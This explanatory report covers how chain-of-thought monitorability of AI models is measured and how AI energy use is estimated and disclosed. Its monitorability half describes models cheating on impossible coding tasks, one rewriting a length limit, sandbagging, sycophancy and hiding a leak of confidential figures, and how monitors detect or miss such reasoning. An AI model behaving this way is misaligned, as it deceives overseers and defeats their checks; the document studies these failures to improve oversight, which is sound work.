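*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler method, in which a language model grades existing chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models scored highly. The method needs no specially built tasks, but a clear and complete explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's tests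 address this by comparing the monitor's judgement with independent evidence of what the model did.

### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's suite comes from the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. It has 13 evaluations, which cover 24 task environments, and they are of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** alter the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, the tester adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A.
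- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solution paths, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the valid paths, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that software can verify. For example, the model gets a coding task whose tests it supposedly can't pass honestly. If it passes, it must have cheated, and the monitor should have noticed.

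Process tests can penalise the monitor for correctly describing a model's solution if that solution is valid but the experts didn't list it.

### The true-positive rate times the true-negative rate

The suite's main metric is g-mean² (the square of a geometric mean):

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs, and four monitors read its reasoning:

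| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs cleared | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 16 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 88% | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Flags everything | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Flips a coin | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50% | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

The g-mean² score is the share of cheating runs a monitor flags multiplied by the share of honest runs it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest runs. When cheating is rare, a monitor that flags nothing would have almost the same accuracy as a careful one. Flagging runs by coin toss gives a g-mean² of 0.25, so a monitor with that score is no better than guessing.

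Even with a good g-mean², false alarms would outnumber correct ones if misbehaviour were rare, as with the judge of rule violations on τ-bench.

Researchers already report the metric in different ways. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which ran six of the suite's tests on 12 models, uses g-mean, the square root of g-mean². The careful monitor would score 0.85 on that scale instead of 0.72. Process tests provide only a true-positive rate, because a wrong answer does not show which steps the model tried. They therefore do not penalise a monitor for flagging too much.

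### Which answers did the hint cause?

Intervention tests need an extra calculation. Suppose a model chooses B on a multiple-choice question in 30% of runs without a hint and in 60% of runs with a hint that points to B. Some of the hinted runs that ended in B would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which.

The tester can still work out a minimum:

- Effect of the hint: 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30
- Minimum share of B answers due to the hint: 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50

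So in 100 runs with the hint, at least 30 of the 60 B answers are due to it. The number could be higher, because the hint may also have stopped the model from answering B in some runs.

The monitor gets a true-positive rate of 1 if it flags at least half of the B answers. If it flags fewer, the tester divides the share it flagged by the minimum share, 0.50. A monitor that flags 21 of the 60 B answers gets 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. If its true-negative rate is 0.90, its g-mean² is 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63.

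This rule is generous because a monitor that flags 30 answers gets a full score even if they are the wrong 30. The test becomes trivial when the hint is weak. If the hint raised the share of B answers from 30% to 31%, the monitor would need to flag only one answer in 31.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the adjusted true-positive rate alone as its score for altered prompts. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 on this version of the metric and 0 on OpenAI's version.

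### A decline that was only noise

One intervention test in the suite alters the prompt to give the model a reason to sandbag, or deliberately perform badly, and the monitor has to recognise this from the chain of thought. The score on this test appeared to fall late in one of OpenAI's large training runs, as if the model's reasoning had become less revealing.

Guan and colleagues traced the decline to noise. By that stage, the altered prompt hardly changed the model's behaviour. The model was making ordinary mistakes, so the monitor was correct to find no sign of sandbagging, but the test counted these judgements as misses.

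It did so because of how OpenAI selected the questions. OpenAI ran each question 30 times with the altered prompt and 30 times without it, then kept every question on which the target behaviour was more common with the alteration. If the alteration has no effect and the behaviour occurs in 30% of runs either way, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 12 percentage points. Nearly half of such questions would show an increase by chance and be kept.

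An obvious remedy is to keep only questions on which the measured effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error (an increase of about 23 points in this example), but this biases the results. A question with a tiny real effect passes only when chance makes the effect look large. The calculation then overstates how many answers the alteration caused, and the monitor's score falls because it did not flag answers that the alteration did not cause.

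The April 2026 revision solves this by splitting the samples. For each version of the prompt, 18 of the 30 runs determine whether the question passes the 1.96 threshold, and the other 12 provide the score. A lucky result in the 18 doesn't inflate the effect measured in the 12. The 12 must also show some increase, so a question with no real effect would pass both checks only once or twice in a hundred.

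When Guan and colleagues applied the new rule to the sandbagging test, fewer than 10% of questions qualified from about training step 600 onwards. OpenAI does not report an intervention score when fewer than 10% qualify, so the apparent decline disappeared. The corrected result doesn't show whether monitorability held steady, because the test could no longer measure it.

The choice of threshold affects which tests are reported. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses g-mean² with a 5% threshold, so it could report a test that OpenAI would leave out.

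### Few questions survive, and they differ between models

In August 2026, researchers who had worked with the released tests published a critique. They gave hints to three sizes of an open-weight DeepSeek model, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They then resampled the runs 100 times to see which questions passed the filter. The questions came from AIME, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MATH (a set of mathematics problems):

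| Question set | Questions | Average share that passed (7B, 14B, 32B) | Questions that passed every time (7B, 14B, 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90 | 20%, 19%, 24% | 9, 7, 15 |
| GPQA | 445 | 17%, 16%, 16% | 24, 31, 26 |
| MATH | 500 | 5%, 3%, 3% | 2, 4, 6 |

MATH would fall below OpenAI's reporting threshold for all three models. On AIME, each model's score would be based on about 17 to 22 questions. With 17 questions, a simple pass rate of 70% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

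The models are also scored on different questions. A model that is confident in an answer may ignore a hint that sways a less capable one, so the question is dropped for the first model and kept for the second. Both scores would be labelled AIME, but they would cover different sets of questions from the exam.

Testers could limit a comparison of two models to the questions retained for both, but there may be very few. If a random fifth of the 90 AIME questions were retained for each model, the two sets would share about four. The real overlap is probably larger, since some hints are more persuasive than others. Using stronger hints would retain more questions, though a hint that is strong for one model can be weak for another.

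The April revision doesn't solve this problem. It rejects questions whose effects may be noise, which makes each score more trustworthy but bases it on fewer questions. The intervention scores are better suited to following one model through training than to ranking different models, though the set of questions can still change between training stages.

### Some "impossible" tasks have honest solutions

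The critique also found a fault in the impossible coding tasks. OpenAI creates them by setting a limit on length or running time far below that of a reference solution. The test relies on the assumption that no honest program can meet the limit.

That assumption is sometimes false. One reference solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program in 93 characters. People often write reference solutions to be readable, with long names and plenty of spacing, so there can be a lot to cut. The test would still record this program as cheating, and a monitor that recognised it as honest would get a lower score.

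A stricter limit caused a different problem in another task, which allowed 20 characters for a solution that originally took 456. The model treated the limit as a typing error and changed it to 2,000. The critics lean towards calling this cheating but accept that the case is not clear-cut.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all the tests in 72 of 750 runs on tasks the critics rebuilt from OpenAI's instructions. In one group, which had time limits and an instruction not to alter the tests, all 14 passes were honest solutions. On the tasks with length limits, the monitorability score varied by about 17 percentage points depending on which passes counted as cheating.

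These rates come from one model, and one person sorted the passing runs into categories, so they may not hold elsewhere. But a single pass achieved without cheating disproves the rule that every pass is a cheat. The April revision changed only how intervention tests select questions, so it did not change this rule. The revision did give outsiders the means to find the fault, although OpenAI withheld some other tests because they use private or restricted data.

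The critics also argue that only outcome-property tests show how well monitoring detects misbehaviour. A model that admits to using a professor's hint might not be as open about deleting files. They would like to test monitors on a collection of real incidents, but doubt that companies would share them.

This is a good reason to give outcome tests more weight, but OpenAI points out that better-behaved models produce fewer cases of misbehaviour to detect. Its rule allows it to report an outcome test with only three positive cases, where one extra detection raises the true-positive rate by 33 percentage points. Tests of harmless behaviour avoid that shortage, but nobody yet knows how well they predict real failures.

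### Results across models and the effect of longer reasoning

In its 2025 study, OpenAI compared its own models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, all of which show their full reasoning. It found most frontier reasoning models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. The OpenAI models did very badly on one test, Scruples, which checks whether the reasoning reveals that a model is agreeing with a user to please them.

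Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, probably because a longer text gives the monitor more evidence. A developer can therefore run a smaller model at higher reasoning effort instead of a large one at low effort, and get similar capability with better monitorability. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". It trained each size of model only once for this comparison, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

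It also helped to ask the model a follow-up question about its behaviour and read the reasoning it wrote before replying, especially when the original reasoning was short. A company could use this to inspect a few suspicious cases closely without paying for long reasoning on every request.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the length of a model's chains of thought affects a comparison. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower in almost every environment, but its chains of thought were also much shorter, and some were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap largely closed for longer ones in three environments, including the impossible coding tasks. It remained in two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that include a patient's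 opinion.

Both comparisons are valid, but for different purposes. A company that will run Astra at medium effort needs the scores at medium effort, because its monitors will have to use those short chains. A researcher who wants to know whether Astra's reasoning reveals less for its length needs the matched comparison. A standard protocol would have to specify which comparison a published score uses, and ideally require both.

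OpenAI also read individual runs to find out why scores differed, and found that several apparent improvements were not real. When monitors saw only actions and answers, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. In two environments, this was a real gain, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another, the difference came mostly from two GPT-5.6 Sol cases that the monitor missed. In a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it hid the leak less well, though it tried just as hard.

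*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that monitorability may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models strongly on the content of their reasoning, because training a model to write acceptable reasoning might make that reasoning less informative. OpenAI's 2025 study found no meaningful loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs, but cautioned that much larger runs could have a different effect.

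OpenAI has since become more pessimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models with better initial training can solve more problems without written reasoning, and concluded that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models scale. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, likewise found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

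## Measuring energy: what is counted, and what companies disclose

Although energy has a physical unit, published figures for similar AI tasks differ by about a factor of ten. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a lack of agreement on which equipment to count. They work at Google, and their paper is one of the few accounts of energy use from inside a large AI developer.

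### Energy, power, carbon and water

Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity, so energy is power multiplied by time. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and finishes a reply in one second uses 0.28 watt-hours (Wh). A chip that draws 500 watts but takes three seconds uses more energy, 0.42 Wh.

Energy efficiency is useful work done per unit of energy, such as replies per kilowatt-hour. A company can become more efficient and still use more energy. If it halves the energy per reply and users then ask for three times as many replies, its total energy use rises by half.

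Reported carbon emissions depend on how the electricity was generated and on accounting rules. Elsworth and colleagues report that the local grids supplying Google's data centres in 2024 emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, but Google's purchases of clean energy allow it to report 94 grams. A prompt that uses 0.24 Wh therefore counts as 0.083 grams of emissions under the "location-based" rule and 0.023 grams under the "market-based" rule, which Google uses. Water use depends on how a data centre cools its machines. A model can have low carbon or water figures because of where it runs, so neither figure shows how much energy it needs.

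### Boundary, unit of work and workload

The measurement boundary determines which equipment's electricity use is counted. The narrowest boundary includes only the chips that run the model. Wider boundaries add the rest of the server, then idle machines and building cooling. Operators express the building's share as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.09 means the building adds 9% to the energy used by the computing equipment. A life-cycle assessment also includes the manufacture of the hardware.

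The unit of work is what the energy is divided by. Changing it can reverse a ranking, as with these two imaginary models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | 0.0010 Wh | 0.0005 Wh |
| Tokens per reply | 200 | 1,000 |
| Energy per reply | 0.20 Wh | 0.50 Wh |
| Share of replies that are right | 30% | 90% |
| Energy per correct answer | 0.67 Wh | 0.56 Wh |

B uses less energy per token and per correct answer, but A uses less per reply. Most buyers care about correct answers or completed tasks, but counting those requires somebody to check the work. Most estimates start from tokens because they are easy to count.

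Energy per query depends on the workload, which is the mix of requests. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a large model uses a median of 0.31 Wh per query when a typical reply is 300 tokens, and 3.91 Wh when it is 5,000 tokens. A company could publish either figure as its "energy per query".

### Training and use

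A developer trains a model once, but the model uses energy every time it answers a prompt. To include training in a figure per prompt, the developer has to divide the training energy by the number of prompts the model will ever answer, so the same model gets a higher figure if people use it less. If training took 50 gigawatt-hours and the model answers 100 billion prompts, training adds 0.5 Wh to each. If it answers a trillion, training adds 0.05 Wh.

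What counts as training is also unclear. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) reports that the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research and development spending on computing at each of three AI companies. The rest went on experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used in development.

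Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) proposes that developers report the impact of training separately from the impact of each use. This is better for comparing models, because neither number then depends on a forecast of how many people will use the model.

### How Google reaches 0.24 watt-hours

Elsworth and colleagues leave training out. They meter the power supplies of the machines that run Google's Gemini app, including machines for smaller models that route and rank prompts. They multiply each machine's power by the time it is assigned to a model, add the overhead of the data centre, and divide by the number of prompts. They exclude users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. In May 2025, the median text prompt came to 0.24 Wh:

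| Component | Full method | Share of total | Narrow method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 58% | 0.10 Wh |
| Server processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% | Not counted |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% | Not counted |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% | Not counted |
| **Total** | **0.24 Wh** | | **0.10 Wh** |

The narrow method imitates a benchmark run on a busy, isolated chip. It counts only the chips' energy, which lowers the figure from the full method's 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.7. It also covers only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, which lowers the figure to 0.10 Wh, a further factor of 1.4. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from counting only the chips.

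The right multiplier for converting a chips-only figure into a total depends on the operator, so 1.7 cannot be applied to every figure. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review* doubled their chips-only figure, and Ostrovsky reports that chips take less than half of the power in an AI data centre, which implies a multiplier above two.

Google has a commercial interest in reporting low energy use, though it presented the higher of its two figures as the correct one. In the company's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) acknowledge that no independent third party has verified the data.

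### What the median leaves out

Google's "median" is not the middle value of all individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues work out the average energy per prompt for each model in the app, rank the models, and find the one that serves the middle prompt. That model's average is the published figure. Suppose an app uses three models:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
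| Small | 60% | 0.2 Wh |
| Medium | 30% | 1 Wh |
| Large | 10% | 10 Wh |

The median is 0.2 Wh because the small model handles the middle prompt. The mean is 1.42 Wh, about seven times as much. Doubling the large model's energy use would raise the mean to 2.42 Wh without changing the median.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very long prompts, or prompts sent to little-used models, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would make the mean unstable. The median is reasonable for telling a user how much energy an ordinary prompt uses, but a grid planner needs the mean, because multiplying the median by the number of prompts does not give the total. The difference matters even without extreme cases. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, including a 31% allowance for idle capacity, spare machines and networking.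 Without the allowance, the mean is 0.56 Wh per query, compared with their median of 0.31 Wh.

The median can also fall when no model has improved. In the example, if the small model had served only 45% of prompts the year before, the median would have fallen from 1 Wh to 0.2 Wh. Google reports that its median fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models. Elsworth and colleagues list smaller models such as Gemini Flash among the causes, but do not say how much of the fall came from moving prompts to them.

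### Agents

A figure for short text prompts is a poor guide to agents' energy use, because a single instruction can trigger dozens of model calls. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates about 150 Wh per prompt (range 60 to 290), roughly 600 times Google's median.

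Hausfather took exact token counts from Claude Code's logs but assumed the energy per token. About 96% of the tokens were earlier material that the agent read again at each step. Re-reading stored text takes less energy than processing new text, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much, the ratio Anthropic uses in its prices, and also tried 1% and 25%.

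The comparison between an agent and ordinary chat depends heavily on the unit of work. Hausfather's estimate for the agent comes to about 0.05 Wh per thousand tokens. An ordinary chat exchange takes about a thousand tokens in total and, on Google's figure, uses 0.24 Wh. The agent therefore appears to be over four times as efficient per token but to use 600 times as much energy per prompt.

Energy use also varies widely between agent users. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) converted estimates for a typical chatbot query into energy per token and applied them to his own Claude Code logs. His median session used an estimated 41 Wh, and Hausfather's about 600 Wh. Both estimates work out to 0.06 to 0.07 Wh per thousand tokens, so almost all of the difference comes from how much work each man gave the agent.

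### Google, OpenAI and Mistral side by side

OpenAI's figure comes from one sentence in a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but did not explain how the figure was calculated.

Mistral, a French developer, published much more a month later. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out a life-cycle assessment of the model Mistral Large 2. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) describes the assessment as covering every phase from hardware manufacture onwards. Mistral reports that a 400-token response emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, uses 45 millilitres of water, and depletes a small amount of minerals. It gives no figure in watt-hours.

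| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 1.14 g of carbon dioxide equivalent |
| Unit of work | A text prompt in the Gemini app | A ChatGPT "query", not defined | A 400-token response from Le Chat |
| Type of average | Median, by model | "Average", type not stated | None, since the length is fixed |
| Boundary | Chips, servers, idle machines, data centre | Not stated | Servers, data centre, manufacture of hardware |
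| Carbon rule | Market-based | No carbon figure | Location-based |
| Basis | Metered | Not stated | Assessment, with some hardware impacts approximated |
| Outside check | None | None | Two consultancies reviewed it |

The published figures do not establish whether ChatGPT or Gemini uses less energy per prompt. Altman's average for ChatGPT is about 40% higher than Google's median of 0.24 Wh for Gemini, but Altman did not specify in his post whether his average is a mean or whether it covers more than the chips. If it is a mean, it should be compared with Google's mean, which is unpublished and probably well above 0.24 Wh, so ChatGPT could be the more efficient of the two. If Altman counted only the chips, adding overheads like Google's would raise his figure to about 0.58 Wh, putting Gemini further ahead.

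Mistral's figure cannot be converted into watt-hours. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the response would have used 23 Wh on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 2.3 Wh on one that emits 500. But some of the carbon comes from making the servers, and Mistral does not say how much.

Carbon figures are not much easier to compare. Google reports 0.033 grams per prompt before rounding, including 0.010 for making the hardware, so Mistral's figure is about 35 times as high. Under Mistral's location-based rule, Google's figure would be about 0.093 grams, and Mistral's would be about 12 times as high. The remaining gap could reflect different models, response lengths, chips or estimates of manufacturing. Mistral calls its study a "first approximation".

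### What companies have disclosed since

These three disclosures date from the summer of 2025. More than a year later, Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had published how the energy use of its models compares. Google must have such numbers, since its method starts with an average for every model in the app.

Anthropic has disclosed the least of the large developers. According to Skeptical Science, it had published no figures per prompt or per token as of August 2026. Its May 2025 system card, quoted in Willison's *11 posts tagged "ai-energy-usage"*, mentions a yearly analysis of the company's carbon footprint by outside experts but gives no results. Even if Anthropic published a total for the company, it would not help a buyer choose between two of its models.

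### Estimating closed models from outside

Without disclosures, outsiders have to work from models they can run. Oviedo and colleagues calculate the energy of a query from the power of a server and the speed at which it produces tokens:

energy (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × tokens in the reply / (tokens per second × 3.6)

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips running at 70% of its 10.2-kilowatt maximum draws 7.14 kilowatts. If it produces 2,400 tokens per second across all users and the PUE is 1.2, a 300-token reply uses 1.2 × 7.14 × 300 / (2,400 × 3.6), or 0.30 Wh. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules into watt-hours. At half the speed and the same power draw, the reply would use 0.60 Wh.

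Oviedo and colleagues used measured speeds for open-weight models and ran the calculation 10,000 times with random values for power, PUE and reply length. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. They assumed fully loaded servers that handle many requests at once (batching). In the version published in *Joule*, they concluded that well-known estimates that don't assume such realistic conditions are 4 to 20 times too high.

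The main weakness of Oviedo and colleagues' estimates is that they use open-weight models to stand in for closed ones, whose size and hardware are secret. Oviedo and colleagues note that the figures from Altman and Google fall within their range. This is only weak support, because the top of the range is almost four times the bottom, it is not known what Altman's figure counts, and Google's includes idle machines while the estimate of 0.31 Wh does not. The method also suits chatbots better than agents, because it leaves out tool calls and fixes the input at 500 tokens, whereas nearly all of the tokens in Hausfather's logs were input. All of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI services.

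Another method estimates energy from a model's visible features, such as its response time. In *SEALing the Gap*, Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on benchmark results for open-weight models of up to 111 billion parameters. The typical error was 5–7% for models within that range but 25–32% for larger ones, which include many of the models people use. For a closed model, the user also has to guess its size and the chip it runs on. An outside check covered only two small models, and the estimates were 22% and 17% too high.

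The most ambitious attempt is CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026. The company measured more than 20 open-weight models in over 2,400 test runs, with different hardware and levels of batching. It then matches each closed model to the open ones whose observed performance is most similar, and uses their measured power to estimate a range. Its main findings are:

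- For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use by a factor of more than 30.
- The larger models in a family, such as Claude Opus, use nearly four times as much energy on average as light ones such as Claude Haiku.
- A typical agentic session uses 27 times as much as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one over 100 times as much.
- In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper one had the higher estimated energy use.
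- Newer models do not use less energy than older ones.

The last finding need not contradict Google's 33-fold improvement, because CLEER compares models on a fixed workload, while Google's median also falls when the app sends more prompts to small models.

CLEER's main weakness is the matching, because two systems can perform alike from outside and use very different amounts of energy. A large model on a lightly loaded server may reply as fast as a small one on a crowded server, and only the developer could check which of these a customer is using. CLEER also cannot confirm the published disclosures, because Sustainable AI Group calibrates CLEER's estimates against them. The Gemini estimates start from Google's figure for chip energy, since outsiders cannot meter Google's chips.

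The default settings in Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* also affect its estimates. Its default PUE is 1.45, compared with Google's 1.09, which alone raises an estimate by a third. Its default carbon factor, for electricity from on-site gas, is 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, almost seven times the factor Google uses. Users can change both. The dashboard also uses the same number of tokens for every model. If one model uses half as much energy per token as another but writes three times as many tokens, it will appear twice as efficient while using 50% more energy. Buyers therefore need to multiply the energy per token by the number of tokens each model uses on their own work.

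Sustainable AI Group is a research and advisory company that offers energy factors for individual models on request and a data feed for carbon-accounting software. It has a commercial interest in the lack of official figures, but it has published its data and code and says that trustworthy measurements from developers can replace its estimates. Outsiders can check its tests of open-weight models, but they can't verify its extrapolation from those models to closed ones.

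Estimates like these are good enough to show large differences. When Hausfather applied three published methods to the same token logs, the totals ranged from about 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours, nearly a factor of five. With errors of that size, an estimated 30-fold gap between two models probably reflects a real difference, but a twofold gap might not, so it is not a good reason for a buyer to choose one closed model over another.

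## Energy benchmarks on models anyone can download

With open-weight models, outsiders can measure electricity use instead of estimating it. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* that a common estimation method, which assumes a chip always draws its maximum rated power, can overstate energy use by a factor of up to 4.1. Even accurate measurements of the same model can differ several-fold, because the energy used per reply depends on how the server is run.

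### Where the energy goes

A server handles each request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip busy with arithmetic. During decode, the model generates the reply one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored results from the text so far (the KV cache). A chip serving only one request spends much of its time waiting for memory but still draws a lot of power.

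Batching reduces this waste because the chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for many requests. Suppose fetching them takes 10 joules and each request adds 0.2 joules. A single request then uses 10.2 joules per token, while 50 requests together use 20 joules for 50 tokens, or 0.4 joules per token.

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models and found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) served seven configurations one request at a time on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each token took an average of 6.6 times as much energy as at full load, with a range from 2.9 to 18.5. The server produced tokens about 11 times more slowly, but its power draw fell only by a factor of 1.5.

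Larger batches make each user wait longer for each token. They also need more memory, since every request has its own KV cache, which grows as the reply gets longer. Long replies therefore limit the size of the batch. Chung and colleagues measured this with one model, Qwen 3 32B, on one chip:

| | Chat, without reasoning | Science problems, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 requests | 128 requests |
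| Average reply | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Energy per token | 0.151 joules | 0.312 joules |
| Energy per reply | 95 joules (0.03 Wh) | 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh) |

The reasoning replies were 11 times as long and took twice as much energy per token, so each one used 23 times as much energy.

Later tokens in a long answer also take more energy than earlier ones. When Yang and Armour had four reasoning models write long answers, tokens in the last stretch of about 8,000 took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first. By then, the server could run only 19% to 37% as many requests at once as at the start, but it still drew 78% to 94% of its initial power. In many models, each new token also takes more computation because the model has more earlier text to process. Multiplying the number of tokens by a fixed rate measured on short answers will therefore underestimate the energy used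 by long ones.

Energy per token tends to rise more slowly than model size. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (*TokenPowerBench*, 2025) found that it rose 7.3-fold between the Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They call this "super-linear", but it is far less than the 70-fold increase in size. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen 3 model of this type, with 30 billion parameters, used 3.6 times less energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters.

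A larger model can use less energy than a smaller one. Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, but Mini's KV cache takes three times as much memory, so Mini can't run in batches as large. Either model can be the more efficient one depending on the batch size, so a benchmark's batching rule can change which one ranks higher.

### Three protocols

The AI Energy Score, led by researchers at Hugging Face and Salesforce, gives models one to five stars for energy efficiency. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025), it launched with 166 models. The University of Michigan runs the ML.ENERGY benchmark. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes an industry benchmark for systems from tiny devices to data centres.

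| | AI Energy Score | ML.ENERGY | MLPerf Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Models | Models and ways of running them | Hardware |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 chips only | Nvidia H100 and B200 chips | Many kinds |
| Tasks | Ten at launch, such as text generation and speech recognition, with reasoning added later | Seven, including chat, coding, reasoning and video generation | A small set of standard tasks |
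| Batching | One request at a time | Full load, at a range of batch sizes | Depends on the test |
| Energy counted | Chips | Chips | Whole system, often with external meters |
| Accuracy requirement | None | None, but users can set a speed requirement | Yes, for each task |
| Who submits results | Anyone for open models, developers for closed ones | The Michigan team, though companies can run the software privately | Participating organisations, which may leave energy out |

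MLPerf Power runs standard tasks on different hardware, so it is mainly useful for choosing a machine, while the other two are more useful for choosing a model. TokenPowerBench is for operators who want to know how much energy their own set-up uses. It records the energy used by the processors and memory as well as the chips, without external meters, and separates prefill from decode. Niu and colleagues found that lengthening prompts from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per output token for the largest Llama model in that test, so a protocol also has to fix prompt length.

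ML.ENERGY imitates a busy service. The tester sends all the requests at once, waits until the batch is full, and stops counting when it begins to empty. The energy per reply is then:

energy per reply = (energy while the batch is full / tokens written in that time) × average tokens per reply

For the Qwen model's chat replies, this is 0.151 × 627, or 95 joules.

The AI Energy Score runs 1,000 queries per task, ten times, with a batch size of 1. According to its documentation, this allows every model to be tested under identical conditions. Chung and colleagues object that a batch size of 1 leaves the chip underused and inflates the results. It is realistic for one person running a model on their own computer, but not for a company with thousands of customers.

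Small batches inflate the energy figures of some designs more than others, which can change how models rank. For example, storing each of a model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, a format called FP8, can save energy. Chung and colleagues found that FP8 used more energy in all seven comparisons at batch sizes of 8 to 16, by a median of 30%. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%. A model tested with one request at a time could therefore score worse because of a change that saves energy in a data centre.

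The lack of an accuracy requirement is a more serious problem. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard of December 2025, the most efficient text generator is distilgpt2, a small model from 2019, at 1.31 Wh per 1,000 queries. It gets five stars, although it would be a poor choice for answering customers' questions. The documentation advises users to look at accuracy as well, but the label shows only energy. Research has a similar gap. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 studies and found that researchers often evaluate the trade-off between energy and accuracy inconsistently.

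### How closed models can take part

The AI Energy Score lets developers test closed models without handing them over. The developer downloads a sealed software package (a Docker container), which checks that it is running on H100 chips, and runs the test on its own premises. The developer then uploads the log files and formally confirms that they are accurate.

Anyone can repeat the test of an open model, but people have to trust the developer for a closed model's score, because outsiders can't check that the model in the container is the one customers use or that the developer runs it the same way in its service. Still, a figure measured under a common protocol would be easier to compare than the companies' own disclosures.

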